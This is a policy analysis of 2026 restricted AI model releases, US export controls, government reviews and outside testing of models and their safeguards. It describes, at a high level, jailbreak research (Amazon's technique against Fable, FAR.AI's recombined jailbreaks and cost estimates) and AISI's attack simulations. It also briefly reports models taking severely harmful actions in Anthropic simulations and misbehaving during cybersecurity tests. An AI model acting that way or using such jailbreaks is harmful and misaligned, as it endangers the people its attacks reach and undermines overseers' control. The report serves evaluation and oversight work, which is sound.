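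The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. The official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and compared the unlocked Fable to a cyber weapon. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws.

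The evidence published since then mostly supports Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an interest in this result. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

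This does not address the government's other concerns. A partner with access to Mythos would not need a jailbreak, so the choice of partners mattered even if Fable's safeguards were excellent.

### Was the directive legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has fairly regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

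Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two powers the letter cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

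It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. If a French bank sends Fable a request, the weights stay on the server and the bank receives only an answer. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But according to the essay, regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

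The government could argue that access to a model gives the technology away, because users can train a rival model on its answers. According to the essay, this argument is doubtful because the rules on releases inside the country do not cover finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct their human-readable code.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks a model's answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. However, he notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to it. Applying the controls only to the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, but it would have barred some of Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly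 including people needed to fix the problem.

On 18 June, four members of the House from both parties asked Lutnick for his legal authority and evidence. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked what would persuade the department to lift the restriction and who would decide. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive.

Customers objected to the effect on security as well. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. They said it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Semafor reports that European officials and other allies complained instead that they now depended on decisions made in Washington.

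### What happened on 26 June?

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models on 26 June, but offered them only to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had requested a limited preview and that OpenAI had told officials who was taking part.

Accounts differ on who had the final say. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government cleared customers through a process in which OpenAI shared names and officials gave feedback. In *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, McNeal (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer".

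OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, and no order required it. But two weeks earlier, by the administration's account, Anthropic had refused a request and then received an order, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that refusing might harm the company.

OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from customers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed to the request because it saw this as the best route to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI judged that Sol fell below its "Critical" level of cyber capability, but acknowledged that tests could not capture every way people might use the model. It might therefore have released Sol in stages even without the request, though perhaps to more than 20 customers.

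On the same day, Lutnick partly relaxed the order against Anthropic. He allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies on an attached list to use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Fable stayed offline, even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos. This may be because the government could check a list of named organisations but not the members of the public who would use Fable. A hospital that was not on the list could use neither model.

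| Date | Step | Order or request? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump sets up voluntary reviews | An order to agencies, an invitation to developers | The president's authority over agencies |
| By 12 June | Officials ask Anthropic to pause, by their account | Request | None cited |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign users | Order | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations |
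| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both models for everyone | The company's way of complying | The order covered only foreign access |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits Sol to about 20 customers | Request | None, and the voluntary framework was not ready |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | Change to the order | The same export powers |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | End of the order | The same export powers |

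### What did the reviews change?

Fable 5 became generally available again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. GPT-5.6 Sol became generally available on 9 July, after 13 days of limited access. Mythos 5 never became generally available, and when the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

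The review of Fable focused on Amazon's report. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but caused the extra false alarms in routine coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic found, the new classifier made Fable less useful to programmers without giving the public much more protection.

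Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft considers four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
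- how much work an attacker must do to use it
- how easily other people could discover it

Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first, because the other models could do the same things without a jailbreak. The scale would make it easier to see whether the two sides disagreed about the facts or about how much risk was acceptable, though it would not remove all disagreement.

CAISI also evaluated Sol, whose abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity had drawn the government's attention. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Quartz does not identify those concerns. OpenAI had planned another two weeks of testing by human experts anyway, so it is hard to tell what the government's review added.

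### What became of the process?

The executive order's 60 days ended on 1 August. The Next Web reports that the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not disclose its contents. The tests and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not. Officials still had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August, when companies met at the White House to review it.

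Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the framework's contents from other reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covered closed models that were state-of-the-art and presented national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. Companies would submit models that were nearly ready to launch, keep them in highly secure environments during the review, and limit their own employees' access. If those reports are accurate, the framework also addresses some risks of internal use.

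The process appears to have left out open-weight models. Their developers would avoid the delay, but some feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. The government would also learn nothing from the process about Chinese models that anyone can download, which worry many officials.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then, companies had also signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House. In December, the government still had a say in who got Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier.

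### Does the government choose users better than a company does?

The table compares the two government-influenced releases with Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, one of the more detailed company schemes.

| | Mythos 5 under the 26 June letter | Preview of GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's program in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the users? | Commerce sets the list | OpenAI suggests customers, and the government comments or approves | Anthropic, with the government for the highest tier |
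| What are the criteria? | "Appropriate safeguards" and the risk of diversion, with no published test | "Trusted partners", with no published test | Published requirements for each tier, plus Anthropic's judgement |
| Can a rejected organisation appeal? | No published procedure | No published procedure | It can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides again |
| What reasons are public? | The press obtained the letters, but the government did not publish its evidence | OpenAI explained its decision, but the government's evaluation is not public | General reasons and test results, but not the reasons for each rejection |

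Anthropic's program is clearly better for applicants on criteria and appeals. A hospital can read the requirements, improve its security and apply again, whereas in June it could not have known what would get it onto the government's list. But not all companies are this open, and Anthropic took months to develop its program, while officials drew up their list in two weeks.

A government has some advantages in choosing users. It may have intelligence that no AI developer could obtain about a foreign company, and it can apply the same rule to competing developers, so that a cautious developer doesn't lose customers to a less cautious one. Congress can demand answers from officials, and a court can overturn their decisions.

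A mistaken refusal can do more damage when it comes from a government than when it comes from a company. A customer that Anthropic rejects can still apply to OpenAI, whereas a government could keep it from using either company's best model. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complaining of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the arrangement an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Lutnick's own description lends this criticism some support. When the controls ended, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

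Officials, like companies, can have motives other than safety. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. When OpenAI released Sol to the public, Altman confirmed that the company was still discussing a possible government stake. This doesn't prove that officials favoured OpenAI, whose model they also held back. But without published criteria, outsiders can't check whether the government had a good reason to give one company an order and the other a request.

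Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should write the rules if the government is going to decide when models are available. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Trahan co-sponsored, would put oversight under civilian leadership. Under Trump's order, the head of the NSA decides which models are covered, using tests that the public cannot see.

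## How can outsiders check a developer's reasons?

A hospital left off a company's or government's list of approved users usually has to take the reasons on trust. A developer that limits a release makes five claims, at least implicitly, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Who can get that evidence | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | It completes harmful tasks that public models can't | Government institutes and evaluators the developer invites | The model without its safeguards, ideally before release |
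| The approved users are suitable | Records of who applied, who got in and what they did next | The developer, and any auditor it admits | Applications, usage records and incident reports |
| The safeguards hold | Skilled attackers try to get past them and fail | Anyone, once a public version exists | An ordinary account, and time before the developer closes it |
| The benefits are real | Repairs that people have installed, or research that others have repeated | Partners and maintainers, and the public where results are open | Findings matched to repairs |
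| Access will widen under stated conditions | Conditions published in advance, and a record of what followed when the developer met them | Anyone, if the developer publishes them | Test results that show whether it has met them |

Outsiders have mostly studied claims about the model's abilities and safeguards, which they can test by giving the model tasks and recording what it does. Checking the other claims depends largely on records that the developer or its partners hold.

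### Is the model as dangerous as the developer claims?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had early access to Mythos Preview. *That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that AISI had to find out whether the model was a real step up in hacking ability and where the risk lay. AISI did not have to judge Anthropic's motives. It had used the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

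The first kind was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attack combines many, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

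Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, which was already on sale. That comparison is more useful than the 73% for judging the restriction, because limiting a model protects people only from what it can do beyond the models attackers already have.

The simulated network in AISI's test had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network, and couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic's more specific claim, about unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, depends on other evidence, such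 as Mozilla's repairs.

In May AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a rise from three to six could easily be chance. The new version also completed Cooling Tower, the institute's simulation of an industrial site, in 3 of 10 attempts. This result is harder to dismiss because no model had completed that simulation before. In April Mythos Preview had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems.

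These tests also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. If a developer restricts a model in April because it is ahead of public ones, somebody should check by autumn whether it is still ahead.

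Anthropic's recent system cards also name METR as an outside tester. In June, Anthropic wrote that METR's results agreed with its conclusion that Mythos 5 remained well below Anthropic's own engineers at AI research, and in September it said much the same about the 5.1 models. The contents list in Mowshowitz's review shows that the November card also has a section on METR's findings. METR's contribution to the June and September cards concerns AI research, so it does not help readers judge whether the model could break into a bank's computer systems.

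METR also publishes some work itself, which lets readers see what the tester found without relying on the developer's summary. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) notes that on 5 November METR released an assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, four days before the company released its 5.2 models.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, examined Fable's safeguards and GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities during the June reviews. The centre may have access to secret intelligence, but the public knows about these two reviews mainly from the companies, which had an interest in describing them favourably. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it published its methods, scores and doubts, so readers can dispute its conclusions, which they can't do for a test they know only from a company's announcement.

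In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) suggest a way to use secret evidence without asking for blind trust. AI safety institutes would work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies, then turn the sensitive findings into guidance that others could use. Outsiders would still have to trust the institute, but an institute that doesn't sell models has less reason than the developer to exaggerate or play down the danger.

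Biology is the hardest area to check, partly because a tester can't have the model help make a weapon to settle the matter. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Experts also disagree about how urgent the problem is. Özcan and colleagues compare reports by the US National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Both organisations found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. RAND was much more worried, partly because it looked at general language models while the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools. A second opinion is therefore useful only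 if it covers the kind of model the developer has restricted.

### What if the developer chooses the testers?

AISI could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic let it. In September, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

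An incident had occurred during AISI's testing of an earlier model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a person rejected the code involved and that investigators found no real-world harm. AISI said the test setup did not reflect commercial use. Anthropic acknowledged in August that failures in security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident. It paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened containment and monitoring.

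That is a reasonable safety motive for a pause. It doesn't fully explain the exclusion, because Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5 when only selected US organisations could use that model. eWeek asks why Mythos 5.1 was different, and Anthropic could answer without revealing anything dangerous.

The timing was also unfortunate, because AISI was well placed to check whether an improvement Anthropic had found also appeared in AISI's own tests. In a new Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour, and it had not yet finished reviewing AISI's transcripts.

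A developer that chooses its testers can get friendlier results by inviting those whose methods suit its model, giving them little time, or limiting them to subjects where it expects the model to do well. Testers who want access to the next model have a reason to word their criticism gently. Even if Anthropic had a good reason for leaving AISI out, other testers may conclude that they could lose access after an awkward incident.

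Developers could reduce the problem by publishing who tested each model, for how long, and with which safeguards removed, as well as which regular testers they left out and why. A legal right to test would go further. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, until President Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). That rule was weaker than a right to test because it did not let officials run their own tests.

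People with no access to a model can still examine what its developer publishes. The Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were but did not evaluate the models, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Similarly, cheema examined the 5.2 card and complained of confusing wording about how often the model recognised tests. A careful reader can notice that a number is missing from a card, but can't check whether the published numbers are right.

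### Do the safeguards hold?

Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone only if its safeguards keep most people from using the abilities it reserves for Mythos customers. FAR.AI, a California research non-profit, has estimated the cost of getting past such safeguards. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes identical tests of four leading models.

FAR.AI studied known jailbreaks and broke them into their basic parts. It then built software that recombined the parts into new jailbreaks, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts seeking help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks. It counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For each model, FAR.AI calculated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

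| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000, with none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000, with none found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every subject, or $24 for cyber alone |

The most secure models cost at least 240 times as much to break as xAI's Grok 4.5. Some successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI says defences already exist for every weakness it found. It also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand because competitors' models already do.

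These results support Anthropic's decision to open Fable to the public, but a criminal gang could afford $14,000. FAR.AI's figures also assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and on some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI did not try every attack, and it stresses that a good result does not certify that a model is safe.

Its definition also leaves out narrower attacks. The technique that Amazon's researchers used on Fable in June worked for one kind of request, and an intruder who wants to break into one hospital may need only one answer. Someone checking a developer's claim should therefore look at both what it takes to develop a universal jailbreak and the worst thing a narrow one can produce.

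FAR.AI notes that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try another. A cautious developer gains little by restricting its model if an equally capable competing model costs $24 to break. But FAR.AI's test measured how easily each model's safeguards can be broken, and a weak model with no effective safeguards may still be less useful to an attacker than a strong one whose safeguards occasionally fail. To judge the danger, you'd need to combine FAR.AI's prices with a test of ability like AISI's. AISI could also repeat its attack simulations using the public versions of the models, with their safeguards in place.

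### What do the companies' own policies require?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are broadly similar. As Toh and Jain describe them, each sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and when a model reaches one, the company must strengthen security and controls on the model's use before widening access. The company itself decides whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the controls are good enough.

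| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold that matters here | Help with known chemical or biological weapons ("CB-1"), or with novel ones ("CB-2") | "Critical" cyber capability |
| A model near or above it | Mythos 5, which Anthropic treated as CB-1 but not CB-2 | GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical |
| What the company did | Gave the public the model with biology safeguards, as Fable 5 | Released it broadly with stronger safeguards |
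| A restriction that the thresholds did not explain | Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited although its policy didn't require it | GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell below Critical but went first to about 20 customers at the government's request |

The table's last row shows a gap in both policies. Their thresholds determine when a model needs more protection, but don't require a developer to justify limiting a model that hasn't reached one. A customer who thinks a restriction is unnecessary therefore can't point to a rule the company has broken. A high rating also doesn't automatically lead to a limited release, as Astra's broad release shows.

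The two companies differ mainly in how they have treated hacking ability. OpenAI has a named level for it, so a reader can ask whether Astra's safeguards were strong enough for a model at that level. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview may have been right, but outsiders have no threshold to check it against.

Anthropic explains some of its changes of mind. When it raised its risk rating for misaligned models to "low", it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Outsiders can dispute an explanation like this even when they can't see all the evidence.

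Policies also differ between companies, and some require much less. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta had released the weights of its latest models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit it to publishing one. They also compared Anthropic's Opus 4, which the company had flagged as a potentially high chemical and biological risk, with an updated version of R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. General benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so the scores don't prove that R1 was as dangerous, and without a common test nobody could tell whether Anthropic had been too strict or DeepSeek too relaxed.

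### What could an auditor inspect?

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page accord has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

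1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also prevent models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
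4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out what they agreed.

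| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring basic internal standards for those controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee, which would check that the company is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

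A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and nobody has set a date by which the auditor must finish. The wording on the board committee is also softer than the rest. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" hold the committee meeting. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee. Each company has to announce its plan for safety controls but doesn't have to publish the auditor's findings, so the public might learn only that an audit took place.

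The accord also does not define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such audits. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business with the company beforehand, use defined criteria and submit to outside quality review. Accreditation rules would probably bring Schellman more customers, but the omissions are easy to confirm, and both companies and critics would benefit from clear rules on these points.

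For a limited release, a well-chosen auditor could inspect much of what outsiders cannot:

- **Applications.** The auditor could take a sample of approved and rejected applicants and decide each case again under the developer's published criteria. If careful competitors keep turning up in the rejected pile, the developer has some explaining to do.
- **Promises by customers.** Anthropic largely takes a customer's word that it has done background checks. An auditor could ask to see them.
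- **Usage records.** These would show whether approved users kept to their declared purposes, and how long the developer took to notice when they didn't.
- **Internal use.** The auditor could compare what the developer forbids customers to do with what its own staff do.

Random sampling works better for finding sloppy procedures than for finding a single attacker. Google's Fairwind Program has more than 650 partners. If one of 650 planned an attack, an auditor who investigated 100 at random would not select that partner about 85% of the time. An auditor would therefore do better to start with the riskiest accounts, then use a random sample to judge the whole scheme.

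The auditor also needs technical help. Desai notes that understanding how models behave doesn't automatically qualify someone to audit a company's controls, or the reverse. An accountant can confirm that a filter was on every day in November, but a tester like FAR.AI is needed to find out whether the filter works.

### Who should decide when to widen access?

*Proposal*, a forum post from 2026, recommends making Project Glasswing permanent as the Glasswing Standard. In its first phase, the leading companies and the government would agree on a fixed group of organisations that get each new model early. Each organisation would regularly publish its opinion on whether the model was safe to release. The reports would be advisory, and nobody would be liable for a mistake. Over time, readers would learn which organisations' judgement to trust.

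Formal approval would come later. The post suggests several possible rules for it, such as requiring a large majority of the early users to agree, or waiting until they report few new bugs and no new dangerous abilities. It estimates two or three months of early access per model, and describes it as a good sign that the scheme would not slow development.

The first phase would be cheap and would give the public opinions from people who had used the model but hadn't built it. The track record would take a long time to become useful, though. Anthropic released four generations of Mythos between April and November 2026. If 50 organisations had judged each one by tossing a coin, about three would have been right about all four. Readers would need more releases, or much more detailed reports, to distinguish good judgement from luck.

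The early users' interests could also affect their reports. A software company may want more time to repair its own products, or a longer lead over a competitor that doesn't have the model. The post favors members with a stake in both security and the economy, so that powerful companies have less reason to oppose the scheme. This might make the scheme easier to set up, but the reports would be more credible if some members had nothing to gain from either answer.

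One commenter made the more basic objection that companies would choose "trustworthy" users from organisations that were already powerful, and that early access would make those organisations even more powerful. Determined attackers would work hard to pass the checks, while busy defenders might not bother. Anthropic had also given Mythos Preview to Glasswing's partners to use, and had not asked them to decide whether it was safe.

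The author replied that developers could rotate the members and watch how they used the model, and that a few dozen organisations are easier to watch than the public. The author has the better argument on misuse. Rotation is a weaker answer to the concern about power because, as the commenter replied, the same few kinds of organisation would keep qualifying. Including small hospitals, volunteer maintainers and critics of the companies would address this objection better than rotating among large security firms.

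The rule about new bugs also needs changing. Under Glasswing, the model found flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them, so a fall in new reports might mean that the software had become safer or only that reviewers were overwhelmed. The share of serious flaws repaired is a better guide to when public release would be safe.

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that developers of models with downloadable weights open each model only as far as they can show that it is safe. AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and testing methods. Most models could remain open to everyone. For a risky but scientifically useful model, only approved researchers could download the weights, as happens with some medical databases. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models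 might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

The sandbox is a form of controlled-environment release, but the approved download is not and could lead to a leak like LLaMA's. Medical databases are also an imperfect comparison, because a leaked database harms the people whose records are in it, whereas a leaked model can help an attacker harm anyone.

Özcan and colleagues want institutes to use "safety cases", which set out precise claims about a system, the evidence for each claim and the argument connecting them. Their scheme puts the burden of proof on the developer that wants to open a model, which makes sense because nobody can recall released weights. It is less useful to someone who thinks a developer is being too strict. A developer could write the same kind of document to justify a restriction, stating which harm it expects, why public models can't already cause that harm, how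 the restriction reduces it, and what evidence would lead the developer to lift the restriction.

Toh and Jain's scheme comes closer to checking for both too much access and too little. It gives a system that meets its tier's safety requirements the broadest access the tier permits. They consider three ways to assign the tiers. Developers can do it quickly but without independent verification, while legal thresholds carry authority but are slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body that examines the developer's evidence and declared purpose. This body could tell a developer to widen access as well as to restrict it. It would need expert staff and access to unreleased models, and it would have to decide before the next model arrived.

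### Which claims has nobody checked?

No outsider has published a check on whether a company approves the right people. The public learned about the April break-in at Mythos Preview from the press. Besides figures on applicants, companies could publish how many accounts they later closed for misuse and how long they took to notice it. These aggregate figures would be of little use to an attacker, and the auditors could confirm them.

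**The benefits.** VulnCheck could count only public flaws and repairs, not the much larger totals that Glasswing's partners report for their own products. The "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in Trump's June order might provide better figures. CGTN reports that the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA are to form it with volunteer companies to find flaws and ways to fix them. If the clearinghouse recorded how many reported flaws companies had repaired, it could publish the total without naming any products.

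**The promise to widen access.** Anthropic followed its June statement about general access by releasing Fable 5, but it has not published conditions under which everyone could use Mythos without approval, and it may never intend to allow that. Google set no date for the wider release of Gemini 4 Carbon, so people waiting for it could not tell whether it was late.

A developer could set conditions for access that outsiders can check. For example, it could let any hospital with secure logins use the restricted model once maintainers have repaired 80% of the serious flaws reported before a given date and a named outside tester has spent $50,000 without finding a universal jailbreak in the public version. These figures are invented, and a developer might have good reasons to choose others. Maintainers could count the repairs and the tester could publish its result, so a hospital that was still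 waiting would know which condition had not been met.
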